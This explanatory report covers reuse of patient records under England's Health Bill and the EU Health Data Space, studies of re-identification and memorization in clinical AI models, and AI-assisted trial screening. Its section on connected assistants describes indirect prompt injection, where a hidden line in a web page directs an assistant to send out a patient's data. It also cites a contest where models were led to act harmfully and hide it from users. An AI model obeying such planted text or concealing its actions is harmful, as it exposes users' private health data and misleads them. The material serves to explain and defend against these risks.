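The House of Commons debated the Health Bill in principle on June 1. The Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026) gives September 7 and 8 as the dates for its final stages there. The bill then went to the House of Lords, where members were examining it line by line in mid-November, according to Just Fair's *Why the Health Bill matters for the right to health* (2026). UK Parliament's official page, *Health Bill* (2026), lists a seventh set of proposed amendments for that stage, dated November 24.

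The debate over safeguards continued in December. *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026), a PoliticsHome opinion article, urged Parliament to write patients' rights and open technical standards into the bill itself. The Lords can still add an opt-out or a ban on using the records for insurance, though the Commons would have to agree. Without such changes, the health secretary would settle many of the details later through regulations, which Parliament can usually only accept or reject as a whole.

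## The European Health Data Space: reuse of records by permit, with a right to opt out

The European Health Data Space is a set of EU rules for using electronic health records across the union's 27 countries. Some rules give patients and their doctors better access to records. Others let researchers and companies apply for a permit to study patients' records without asking each patient first, although anyone can opt out. The EU law creates a new legal route to records for research, with a public body deciding on each application, whereas England's Health Bill would leave the existing routes unchanged.

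*Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sets the rules. It entered into force in March 2025 but applies in stages.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| March 26, 2027 | The general rules. Countries must by then have named the bodies that will decide on applications |
| March 26, 2029 | Access for patients and doctors to patient summaries and prescriptions, and secondary use of most kinds of data |
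| March 26, 2031 | Access to test results, scans and discharge reports, and secondary use of genetic, clinical trial and some other data |
| March 26, 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join the cross-border system for secondary use |

These dates may slip because countries must first connect hospital software, build secure computer systems and set up the new bodies. Germany has repeatedly postponed its national electronic records (Cervera de la Cruz, Hazel and colleagues, 2026, *Driving AI Health Innovation through the European Health Data Space*).

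### Rules for care

The rules on care mostly strengthen rights that patients already have under the GDPR. If the patient with the A1c of 8.1 percent lived in Munich, from 2031 she could see new lab results online for free as soon as her hospital recorded them, though Germany could delay access to serious results until a doctor had explained them. She could also hide parts of her record from doctors. They would not see that she had hidden anything, but a doctor could open the hidden parts if her life were at risk.

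She could also see who had opened her record, when, and which parts, for at least three years. This is an improvement on HIPAA, under which a hospital's list of disclosures leaves out disclosures made for treatment. But the log only has to identify the provider or person who looked, so it may not name an AI contractor whose software summarized her chart.

If a patient from another EU country fell ill in Spain, a doctor there could open her records through a cross-border network. Companies that sell record software will have to include one component that exchanges records in a common European format and another that logs access, and test both before selling the software.

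### From application to permit

For secondary use, "health data holders" must supply data when a public body requests them under a permit. These holders include hospitals, insurers, disease registries, drug companies and makers of wellness apps. The European Union regulation lists 17 categories of data, including health records, insurance claims, genetic data, readings from medical devices and data from finished clinical trials.

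A data holder cannot refuse to supply records because it objects to a project, and one that deliberately delays can face daily fines. English GPs complained that nobody had consulted them about Foresight, but under the EHDS a German hospital would have no right to block a similar project. Individuals and businesses with fewer than ten employees are generally exempt from this duty unless their country decides otherwise. The patient's hospital would therefore have to supply her A1c, but a small family practice probably would not.

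Data holders must share even data that contain trade secrets, but the public body has to protect the secrets and refuse access if it can't. According to Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed compulsory sharing, arguing that it would discourage companies from doing research in Europe.

Suppose a company in Lyon needs hospital records from France and Germany to train a model that predicts which people with diabetes will develop kidney failure. It applies to a health data access body, the public authority that each country must appoint to decide on such requests. One application can cover both countries. The company must name everyone who will work with the data, describe the records it wants, list the computing tools it needs and justify any request for data that are not anonymous.

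The data can be used only for purposes on a fixed list. Only public bodies can use the data for public health surveillance, policymaking and official statistics. Anyone can apply to use it for teaching, improving care or health research, which expressly includes product development and the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms". The regulation prohibits using the data for decisions that harm people, such as denying them a job, insurance or a loan. It also prohibits using the data for advertising or to develop harmful products, including ones designed to be addictive.

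The access body then checks that the company needs the data, has suitable expertise and can prevent misuse. It has three months to decide, the hospitals have three months to deliver the records, and the access body normally has two more months to make them available. The total is eight months, or 14 if the access body and the hospitals each take the three-month extension allowed by the regulation. The company may have to pay fees to cover the costs. Its permit can last up to ten years and can be extended once, by up to ten more.

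The access body must publish each application, its decision and its reasons, so the patient in Munich could find out why it gave a company access to records like hers. American patients usually cannot read a hospital's contract with an AI vendor.

### Working in the secure environment

The Lyon company's staff log in to a secure processing environment to work with the records, and the company does not receive its own copy. The environment works much like the NHS system that held Foresight. Only the people named in the permit may use it, and it logs what they do. The records are anonymous if that is enough for the purpose. Otherwise the company works with pseudonymised data, and only the access body or a trusted third party holds the key. The access body reviews what the company wants to download and releases only non-personal data, such as a table of totals.

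Users may not try to identify patients. Doing so, taking personal data out of the environment, or using the data for a prohibited purpose can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The access body can also revoke the permit and exclude the company from the system for up to five years. HIPAA does not prohibit companies that buy de-identified records from trying to identify the patients.

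Patients can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the rules, and a nonprofit group can complain to the access body on their behalf. These remedies are better than HIPAA's, but a patient would still have to find out that something had gone wrong.

The arrangement also creates a new risk, because an access body that combines records from many hospitals before replacing the identifiers would be an attractive target for hackers. Hospitals can instead replace the identifiers before sending the records, and the regulation encourages doing this as early as possible. However, if hospitals use different codes for the same patient, the access body cannot tell that the records belong to one person.

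### Training an AI model on European records

From 2029, an AI company based in the EU should be able to train a model on European patients' records without their individual consent. The kidney model fits the permitted purposes well, but a general chatbot is a harder case. The regulation's introduction refers to AI algorithms "that could be used in healthcare", which might include a chatbot that millions of people ask about their symptoms. The access body must also find that the records are necessary and proportionate for the purpose, however, and a company would struggle to show that it needs them for a product that also writes emails and code. It would have a better chance with a separate model built for health care.

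Taking the finished model out of the secure environment may be harder than getting permission to train it. Only non-personal data may leave that environment, and published results may contain only anonymous data. The download rule does not mention trained models. The EU's data protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because someone may be able to extract records from it. An access body could therefore ask the Lyon company to prove that its model reveals nothing about individual patients. If the company failed, it could not put the model into a product.

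Computing capacity could also be an obstacle. A model that predicts kidney failure from lab results may need only modest hardware, but training a large language model takes thousands of specialized chips, which a public body's secure environment is unlikely to have.

American companies face an additional barrier. An applicant based outside the EU is eligible only if its country has joined the cross-border system or gives EU applicants access to health data on terms no more restrictive than the EU's own. Non-EU countries can't join the system until 2035. The second route isn't tied to that date, but it requires a formal decision from the European Commission. Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues consider an early decision in favor of the United States unlikely, partly because the US has no general data protection law comparable to the GDPR.

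One suggestion is for American companies to work with a European partner or set up a subsidiary in the EU, which could apply for permits itself. This makes the barrier rather low for a large company such as OpenAI, which already has an Irish subsidiary. The subsidiary would still have to follow the GDPR's rules on sending personal data abroad. Even anonymous data could face restrictions if they carried an unusual risk of re-identification, as records of a rare disease might.

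A company can also avoid the permit system by contracting with a hospital for access, which the regulation does not affect. A deal like DeepMind's with the Royal Free would therefore remain possible in the EU. The GDPR would apply, but the company would not need a permit, a secure environment or a public explanation, and patients' opt-outs from the new system would not cover the deal. Hospitals that want payment or a share in the product may prefer such a deal, since the permit system compensates them only for the cost of preparing data.

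### What a trial sponsor can do

Drug companies often struggle to find enough people for their trials, but they cannot use the European Health Data Space to find and contact patients. A sponsor that needs 600 adults with an A1c above 8 percent and reduced kidney function would see coded records at most. It could not obtain the key to the codes and would risk a fine for trying to identify anyone.

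The sponsor could still find out how many eligible patients there are through a health data request, the regulation's simpler procedure for applicants who want only statistics. The access body counts the patients and returns an anonymous table, so the sponsor never works with the records. The purpose must be on the permitted list, and planning a trial should usually qualify as health research or product development. If the table showed 400 eligible patients at a hospital in Munich and 15 at one in Bonn, the sponsor would know where to open a trial site.

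The access body has three months to assess the request and, where possible, another three to answer it, so some patients' A1c will have improved by the time the table arrives. For a rare disease, a count of two at a named hospital might reveal who the patients are, so the access body would probably have to combine counts from several hospitals.

With a full permit, the sponsor could study coded records to see, for example, how many more people would qualify if it relaxed the limit on kidney function. It might also use the records of patients on standard treatment as a comparison group.

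Findings can still reach individual patients. A user who discovers something significant about a patient's health must tell the access body, which informs the hospital or other holder. The holder can then tell the patient or her doctor, depending on national law, without the user learning who she is. This route does not suit a sponsor that wants to tell a patient she qualifies for its trial, because that is information about the trial more than a finding about her health, and recruitment is not among the permitted purposes.

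The sponsor would instead have to ask the Munich hospital to search its own charts and invite patients under the GDPR and German law. This would be slower than contacting patients directly, but the invitation would come from a hospital that already holds their records. A patient who had opted out of secondary use would not appear in the sponsor's table, but the hospital might still invite her, because her opt-out does not apply to its own search.

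### The dispute over the opt-out

The Commission's 2022 proposal contained no right to opt out of secondary use. The European Parliament wanted one, while national governments wanted each country to decide. The final regulation gives everyone in the EU the right to opt out at any time, without stating a reason, and to change their mind later.

Drug companies warned that an opt-out would damage research. Their best argument concerns who opts out, which can matter more than how many do. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 people with diabetes, 10,000 also have a psychiatric diagnosis. If 30 percent of those 10,000 opt out but only 5 percent of the others do, 92,500 records remain. That is plenty for most studies, but the share with a psychiatric diagnosis falls from 10 percent to about 7.6 percent. A model trained on the remaining records would learn less about these patients and might make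 worse predictions for them. Researchers could partly correct for this if access bodies published opt-out rates by age, region and broad type of illness.

Patients' and privacy advocates argued that people should have a choice about the reuse of their records because they gave their doctors the information in confidence, to get treatment. Some wanted to require companies to ask for consent first. That would protect people who never hear about the system, but it would also exclude everyone who ignored the request, and the people who replied would be unlikely to represent the whole population.

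An opt-out is a reasonable compromise if people know about it. Without one, the data might still have been incomplete, because patients who distrust the system can tell their doctors less.

Countries can pass laws that override opt-outs, but only for public bodies or organizations carrying out public health tasks or working on a public authority's behalf. The data must be necessary for a purpose such as public health surveillance or research of important public interest, and there must be no other timely and effective way to get them. A drug company working on its own product could not use this exception, but one commissioned by a health ministry might.

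The bodies running the system will have to explain the opt-out to the public while wanting few people to use it. Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out*, offer non-binding advice from an EU-funded project of national health agencies. They want the information to be neutral and not to present opting out as undesirable, but they also hope good communication will reduce "unnecessary opt‑outs". Since patients don't have to give a reason, it is hard to see how an official could judge which are unnecessary.

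### Records that an opt-out does not reach

Opting out affects only permits approved afterwards. If the patient in Munich opts out in May 2030, access bodies must leave her identifiable records out of any permit they approve after that. The Lyon company's permit dates from April 2029, so the company could keep using her coded record until 2039. If the permit were extended, and the extension counted as part of the original permit, the company could continue until 2049.

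In principle, whoever holds the key could find a patient's row and delete it. But removing people partway through a study would change its results, and it would not undo any AI training already done. The regulation avoids these problems by not requiring deletion. This is convenient for researchers, but a patient who reads that she can opt out "at any time" may reasonably expect opting out to stop the projects already using her record.

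Misek and colleagues stress that an opt-out also doesn't cross borders, so a patient once treated in Austria would have to opt out there as well. It does not cover anonymised data, or uses outside the new system, such as a cancer registry that supplies researchers under national law. Countries may separately let patients opt out of sharing records for care, but that would not opt them out of research.

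Some holders may be unable to find the records of a patient who has opted out. Under the regulation, a holder that no longer needs to know whose data it has does not have to collect or keep identifying information just to honor an opt-out. Misek and colleagues treat this provision as confirming that the opt-out does not apply to anonymised data. But its wording seems broader, and could also cover a research collection that has destroyed its list of names but still holds detailed records from which someone with other information might identify a patient.

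According to the guideline, countries may let people refuse only particular uses, types of data or kinds of user. Germany could, for example, let the patient share her A1c with universities but not with companies, which would suit people who object mainly to commercial use. But each country can design its own options, so someone with records in three countries might have to make three different sets of choices.

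## Experiments on what leaks: re-identifying patients and extracting records from AI models

Experiments suggest that people can sometimes trace de-identified medical records to patients, and that AI models can repeat parts of the records they were trained on. Hospitals and companies that share records often rely on claims that neither happens. Researchers have matched de-identified hospital notes to patients at low rates, though far more often than chance would predict. Models repeat parts of records mostly to someone who already holds part of the same record. Assistants that can both read records and use the internet carry a separate risk, because malicious text can lead them to send data out.

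### Finding one person in a town of 30,000

Suppose the patient with the A1c of 8.1 percent lives in a town of 30,000 people whose ages are spread evenly over 80 years. There are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex. The chance that no other resident shares hers is (1 − 1/58,400)^29,999, or about 60 percent, so roughly 18,000 residents have a unique combination. Anyone with a file that gave her town, birth date and sex could look for the same details on a voter roll to find her name. The match could be wrong, because the roll leaves out people who haven't registered.

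The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the Massachusetts governor's medical records by linking them to public records, and her work influenced the design of safe harbor. She estimated from census data that ZIP code, sex and birth date single out 87 percent of Americans. A later analysis of the same census put the figure at 61 percent, according to Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*.

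Safe harbor cuts the birth date to a year, which makes patients much harder to re-identify, but leaves the medical details in. The table assumes that the three-digit ZIP area contains only this town, which is close to the smallest area the rule allows. The rates of illness are made up.

| What the record reveals | Residents who match |
|---|---|
| Sex and full birth date | 1 or 2 |
| Sex and birth year | About 188 |
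| Also diabetes (1 in 10) | About 19 |
| Also kidney disease (1 in 4 of those) | About 5 |
| Also a broken wrist from falling off a horse | Probably 1 |

Privacy researchers call the number of matching people k. Even when k is 1, the attacker still needs a second source that connects the details to her name, such as a neighbor who knows about the horse.

Weatherhead and colleagues simulated a doctor who describes a patient to a chatbot one detail at a time and never mentions a safe harbor identifier. They used 133,262 synthetic records and up to 11 details, such as age group, main diagnosis and main medication. By the end, 79.9 percent of a sample of 5,000 patients belonged to a group of fewer than five patients with the same details, and 64.6 percent were unique. The group typically fell below five after seven details, or after four if the doctor started with the rarest. The groups would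 be larger in a real state with millions of residents, but doctors also tell chatbots more than one diagnosis and one medication, which would make the groups smaller.

### What scrubbed notes still reveal

Identifiers are harder to remove from clinical notes than from tables. Software may miss some, and its performance at one hospital doesn't reliably predict its performance at another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained tool that found only 39 percent of the names in a set of nursing notes, while simple dictionary tools found 97 percent. Language models may do better, but Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, question the near-perfect results that researchers often report for them and raise the problem of lost clinical information.

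A medical note still describes a patient's life after every identifier is removed. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much such notes reveal, using 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They removed identifiers with a standard tool and trained a small language model to guess six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note. They then ran the model on notes from patients it had not seen, found everyone in a patient database who matched its guesses, and picked one of them at random.

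The attack's chance of success is the chance that the matching group includes the right patient multiplied by the chance of picking her from it. For example, if the group has 100 members and includes her 34 percent of the time, the attack succeeds 0.34 percent of the time, or for about one patient in 300. This was the best rate the researchers achieved. Always guessing the most common answers would have succeeded 0.0091 percent of the time, or for about one patient in 11,000.

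The model inferred sex almost perfectly. It predicted patients' boroughs from the diagnosis alone only slightly better than chance, scoring 58.6 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored 78.4 with the scrubbed note and 82.8 with the full one, so scrubbing removed little of what the text revealed about where people lived. This may be partly because the scrubbing tool missed some identifiers, which would have helped the model.

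The experiment gives the attacker an important advantage, a database of all the patients. The month of a note is useful only to someone who knows when each patient visited the hospital. An insurer or a thief with stolen hospital data might know this, but voter rolls don't include this information. In other respects the experiment understates the risk, because the model was a 2018 design and picking at random from the group is about the weakest attack possible.

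The researchers also calculate that accepting a 0.34 percent risk would expose more than 800,000 of the 278 million Americans who live in cities, but this doesn't follow from their data. The six facts have only 5,760 possible combinations, so in a population that size an average combination would fit about 48,000 people. The estimate would make sense only if the attacker had a separate patient list for each hospital.

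### Agents that search the web

An attacker can now give the scrubbed text to an AI agent and ask it to search the web for the person. This attack used to take skill and many hours, which protected people. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested agents on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. With the fewest clues per person, the agents identified 79.2 percent of people, compared with 56.0 percent for an older matching method.

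Interviews are closer to clinical notes, since people describe their work and lives in their own words. Li (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026) linked 6 of 24 anonymized interviews with scientists to specific publications, using ordinary tools and a few prompts. The interviews came from a set of 1,250 that Anthropic had published. Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*, 2026) searched the whole set and verified matches for 43 interviews, or 3.4 percent.

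Nobody outside Anthropic could check which interviews the agents had failed to identify, so Wen and Li wrote 822 synthetic ones based on real people who had discussed their careers on Reddit. The best agents named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of these interviews. When the six strongest agents were confident in an answer, they were right 89 to 97 percent of the time. An attacker could therefore use only the confident answers, which makes the agents more dangerous than their overall success rate suggests.

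Masking names, places and organizations did little to prevent re-identification. At least one agent still succeeded on 85.3 percent of a sample, although the sample included only interviews that agents had identified before the masking. Telling the agent to respect privacy lowered accuracy from 75.1 to 21.6 percent. But in 37 percent of the answers that withheld a name, the agent had already found it in its search.

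These results probably exaggerate the danger to an ordinary patient. The people in the synthetic interviews had put their careers online, whereas most people with diabetes have not published anything about it. The 3.4 percent from real interviews is a better guide, though those interviewees were also professionals, some of whom had publications to find. Patients are most at risk when their notes mention something also reported in a newspaper or on a website, such as a car crash, an unusual job or a sporting title.

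### What models repeat

A language model can memorize some passages of its training text. Researchers measure this by giving the model the opening of a training record and checking whether it continues with the exact text. A common test is whether it reproduces 30 tokens (words or parts of words) in a row.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 hospital records from Yale's health system with the identifiers deliberately left in. Given the first 50 tokens of a record, one version reproduced a 30-token passage 2.3 percent of the time, while the same model without this training never did. With the first 500 tokens, the rate rose to 28 percent, but the model without this training also reached 7 percent because medical notes contain a lot of repeated and standard wording.

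Across 10,000 outputs, the trained model reproduced 3,192 identifiers: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may belong to doctors, such as those who signed scan reports. De-identifying the records before training would have prevented much but not all of this. When the researchers read 200 outputs that overlapped with the original records, they found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, including histories of drug use and family relationships.

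Developers can't easily avoid memorization by stopping training early. In the Yale experiment, memorization climbed by the third or fourth pass through the data, but the model's diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. Removing duplicate records doesn't solve the problem either. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) reports that a near-copy of a passage can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Hospital notes contain many near-copies, because doctors often paste yesterday's note into today's and change a few lines.

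### How much the attacker must already know

A stranger would rarely have the first 500 tokens of someone's chart, and a team led from MIT designed its experiment around this. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) tested EHRMamba2, which was trained on de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Much like Foresight, it generates sequences of medical codes instead of text.

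The researchers first gave the model only a patient's demographic details, then the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the patient's record, with any code directly related to a sensitive condition deleted. They had the model generate many possible continuations and flagged the patient if more than 30 percent of the continuations contained the condition. The table shows how many patients they flagged.

| Condition | Demographics only | 10 codes | 20 codes | 50 codes | Share correct with 50 codes |
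|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0 | 6 | 8 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 0 | 49 | 41 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 0 | 8 | 11 | 202 | 72% |

Knowing someone's age was therefore not enough to extract a diagnosis. With 50 codes, the model was often right, but a correct answer is not necessarily a leak. One record showed a very low count of certain immune cells, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might have. The researchers call this generalization, meaning the model has learned something about medicine rather than about this patient. They were more worried about a 48-year-old who went to the emergency department after several falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 percent of continuations. Even that could be generalization, since heavy drinkers fall more often.

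The researchers changed the patient's age slightly and ran the model again. If the prediction holds, the model is probably relying on a general pattern, but if it disappears, the model may have memorized that patient's data. In two cases they describe, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the predictions held for people of similar ages.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News (*MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*) that there is "very little risk of harm" if an attacker must already know a dozen lab results with their dates. Someone with that much of the chart hardly needs the model. This argument is convincing for strangers, but less so for an insurer or a former husband who knows most of a patient's history and wants the one diagnosis she has kept private. It is also less reassuring for people with rare conditions, who are easier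 to identify. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review, also notes that models memorize rare passages at much higher rates than common ones.

Ordinary data theft remains a larger problem for most patients. MIT News counted 747 breaches in HHS's records over 24 months, each affecting more than 500 people. A hacker who gets into a hospital's database can read diagnoses directly, without extracting them from a model.

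### Guessing who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out only whether a person's record was used to train a model. The answer can be sensitive by itself, for instance if the model was trained on patients of an HIV clinic. The attack relies on models being slightly more confident about text they were trained on.

In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack could identify the training data of Llemr, a model that answers questions about health records. They used 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the training data and 10,000 the model had not seen. Given one of each, the attack would pick the training pair 54 percent of the time. When set to wrongly flag at most 1 percent of the unseen pairs, it identified 1.46 percent of the training pairs.

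That is almost useless in practice. If a hospital trained a model on 10,000 of a city's million residents, an attacker who tested everyone would correctly flag 146 people and wrongly flag 9,900. Other models leak more, so a low score for one model doesn't show that another is safe. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports about 73 percent on the same scale for two small models trained on medical text. *De-identification is not enough* (2024) found the attack "quite successful" on a classifier trained on de-identified notes. Replacing those notes with synthetic ones, which GPT-3.5 wrote from key phrases in the originals, did not solve the problem.

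### Hostile instructions to a connected assistant

An assistant can leak a record even if no model was trained on it. Suppose the patient connects her chart to a chatbot and asks it to summarize a web page about diabetic diets. Someone has hidden a line in the page telling AI systems to pass on information about the user. The assistant receives her request, her lab results and the page as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden line as if it were her instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attack requires private data, text from a stranger and some way to send information out.

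OpenAI's July redesign brought these closer together by making connected records available in every conversation. Hospital charts also contain text from outside, such as patients' messages and letters from other clinics. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), on AI agents in health care, warns that hostile text written in clinical language could also influence treatment decisions.

The largest public test was a contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to get 13 models to do something harmful and hide it from the user. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5 percent for the most resistant model to 8.5 percent for the least resistant. The participants could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't. But attackers can reuse successful attacks, and those that beat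 the most resistant models also worked on others 44 to 81 percent of the time.

Such rates depend heavily on how researchers score attacks. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a scorer that counted an attack as successful whenever the assistant used the tool the attacker wanted, even if it used the tool harmlessly. This scorer gave a success rate of 21.7 percent, when the true rate was 1.2 percent.

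TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that the security company Radware showed that hostile text could exploit ChatGPT's connected apps, and that OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports another flaw, which could let a single malicious prompt send out a user's messages and uploaded files without approval.

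One defense is to block the routes by which an AI model could send data out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a setting that limits browsing to stored copies of web pages and switches off some features entirely. This works even when hostile text has misled the model, so it is more dependable than training the model to ignore such text. However, it also prevents the assistant from checking today's drug warnings. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported in February that hospitals using ChatGPT for Healthcare could turn it on, while consumers would have to wait. OpenAI concedes that some risk remains. Hostile text can still distort an answer, and any app that the hospital leaves connected could still carry data out.

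### Defenses for shared and training data

Expert determination can account for the fall from the horse, which safe harbor's checklist ignores, and S. 3097 would make expert determination the minimum standard for the data it covers. HHS sets no numerical limit on re-identification risk, but Ontario's privacy commissioner has used 0.09, about one chance in 11, according to *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026). That paper proposes running a simulated attacker on each document before release. The attacker produces a list of candidates that contains the true patient with a chosen level of confidence, and the hospital would hold back or further edit any document whose list is too short.

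The NYU attack's 0.34 percent would easily pass Ontario's threshold, but it is an average, and a few patients could still be identifiable by anyone. To protect them, an expert has to delete unusual details or make them less specific, and those may be the details researchers wanted. The expert's assessment also goes out of date as new data appear online and agents improve. RIMEDA, a grading method set out in *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, draws mainly on attacks against tables, so an expert judging free text has less evidence to use.

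Secure environments, such as the NHS system that held Foresight, keep outsiders from running a web-searching agent on the records. However, they limit computing power and the removal of trained models, and they don't stop an approved user from recognizing a neighbor. Hospitals can also train a shared model without pooling their records, by exchanging only model updates. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* describes recovering diagnoses and medications despite this arrangement.

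Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a model. The developer caps each record's influence during training and adds random noise. The probability of any result with a patient's record included is at most e^ε times its probability without the record, plus a tiny allowance. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so including the record barely changes the probability of any result. If ε is 4, the factor is about 55, which is a much weaker guarantee.

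The noise also makes the model worse. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, compared ways of training small models to assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. With ε at 4 or 6, the best method kept at most 63 percent of the performance of a model trained without privacy, though membership inference did no better than chance. A hospital would be unlikely to accept that loss in a tool that doctors rely on. *PrivMedChat* (2026) found only a modest loss for a medical chatbot, so the size of the loss seems to depend on the task. Differential privacy does not protect the original records, which the developer still holds, and it does not stop a model from correctly inferring a patient's illness from general patterns.

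The surest protection against memorization is to keep records out of training and let the model read them only when someone asks a question, as ChatGPT for Healthcare does with Epic. This approach gives up the accuracy gained by training on records, which in the Yale experiment raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 48.6 to 54.8 percent. The conversations remain exposed to hackers, court orders and hostile instructions, and the company must also keep them out of training.

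## RECTIFIER at Mass General Brigham: reading hospital records to find trial participants

Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, has tested an AI tool called RECTIFIER that reads patients' charts to find people who could join a clinical trial. In a randomized experiment published in February 2025, staff who used it found 458 eligible patients, while staff who read the charts themselves found 284. Tools like this don't need to train on the charts they read, which avoids the risk that a model will memorize them. But they read the charts of many people who will never hear about the trial, and US rules usually let hospitals do this without asking the patients.

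### Why prescreening is slow

Every trial has criteria for who can take part. A heart failure study, for example, might require current symptoms and exclude anyone who takes a certain drug. Prescreening means reading patients' records to find those who may qualify, before anyone asks them to join. A database query can filter patients by age, diagnosis code or lab result, but symptoms and past illnesses often appear only in doctors' notes, which someone has to read.

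Checking a patient's records for trial eligibility took a coordinator about 20 minutes at a university health center in San Antonio, according to Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) in *Translating evidence into practice*. Cancer charts can take much longer. Rosenthal (2025) tested an AI system at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer center, on 731 breast cancer patients who had 88,518 documents, or about 121 each.

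Staff who have to read this much miss eligible patients. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) cites research suggesting that clinicians may overlook up to 60 percent of them. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 22.7 percent of interventional cancer trials end early, about a third of them because they struggle to enroll patients. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* notes that fewer than 10 percent of adults with cancer join a trial, although most say they would be willing.

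### From the database to a phone call

A trial of a diabetes drug might need adults with an A1c above 8 percent and reduced kidney function, and exclude anyone who has had pancreatitis. The hospital first runs an ordinary database query, which finds a patient with an A1c of 8.1 percent and qualifying kidney results. The query misses her pancreatitis because another hospital treated it nine years ago and her own doctor mentioned it only once, in a note.

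The software then divides her notes into short passages and retrieves the few that seem most relevant to pancreatitis, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A language model answers the question from those passages, and in some systems it also cites the sentence it used. The software repeats this for every criterion it couldn't check from the database alone. If the model finds the old pancreatitis, the software drops her from the list. If not, staff check her chart, and someone may call her.

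Screening can go wrong at any stage. The query will skip a patient if nobody entered the right code, and the retrieval step may miss the one sentence that matters. Repeated text makes that sentence harder to find. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) cites an analysis of outpatient notes in which 70 percent of the text came from templates or earlier notes. The model can also misinterpret the retrieved text. In San Antonio, the software wrongly selected two patients with Lewy body disease for an Alzheimer's disease trial.

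Some systems let the software decide only the clearer cases. The system at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided 61.9 percent of cases by itself and sent the rest to staff. Together, the software and staff were 98.6 percent accurate on past records.

### The randomized trial

Researchers first tested RECTIFIER on old charts. Aggarwal and Bhatt report that it recognized 92.3 percent of eligible patients (its sensitivity) and correctly rejected 93.9 percent of the others (its specificity). Study staff had a sensitivity of 90.1 percent and a specificity of 83.6 percent. The 2025 experiment tested whether RECTIFIER would help a trial that was still recruiting.

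That trial was COPILOT-HF, a study of a program to improve treatment for heart failure. *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models*, a registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a database query that would first select potentially eligible patients. The researchers randomly assigned 4,476 patients to two groups. For one group, RECTIFIER read the notes and staff quickly reviewed the charts of those it judged eligible; for the other, staff read the charts without it. After a set period, navigators called the eligible patients without knowing which method had selected them, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*.

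| | RECTIFIER, then staff | Staff only |
|---|---|---|
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Share of eligible patients who enrolled | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The main outcome was how quickly the researchers established that a patient was eligible. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) gives a hazard ratio of 1.78, meaning that at any given time the researchers were establishing eligibility at a rate about 78 percent higher with RECTIFIER than without it. The hazard ratio for enrollment was 1.79.

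The people RECTIFIER helped find were about as likely to enroll as the others (last row of the table), which is some evidence that it didn't find more patients only by being less strict. The enrollment result is less certain than the eligibility result because only 54 people enrolled. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 35 to 19 about 4 percent of the time.

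The experiment mostly measured speed. With more time, staff in the manual group might have found many of the patients they hadn't reached. It covered one trial in one hospital system. Staff did not routinely check the patients RECTIFIER rejected, so nobody knows how many eligible people it missed. Three of the researchers, including lead author Ozan Unlu, hold equity in the company AIwithCare, and two of them reported grants from drug companies. Random assignment and navigators who didn't know which screening method was used make it harder for such interests to affect the result.

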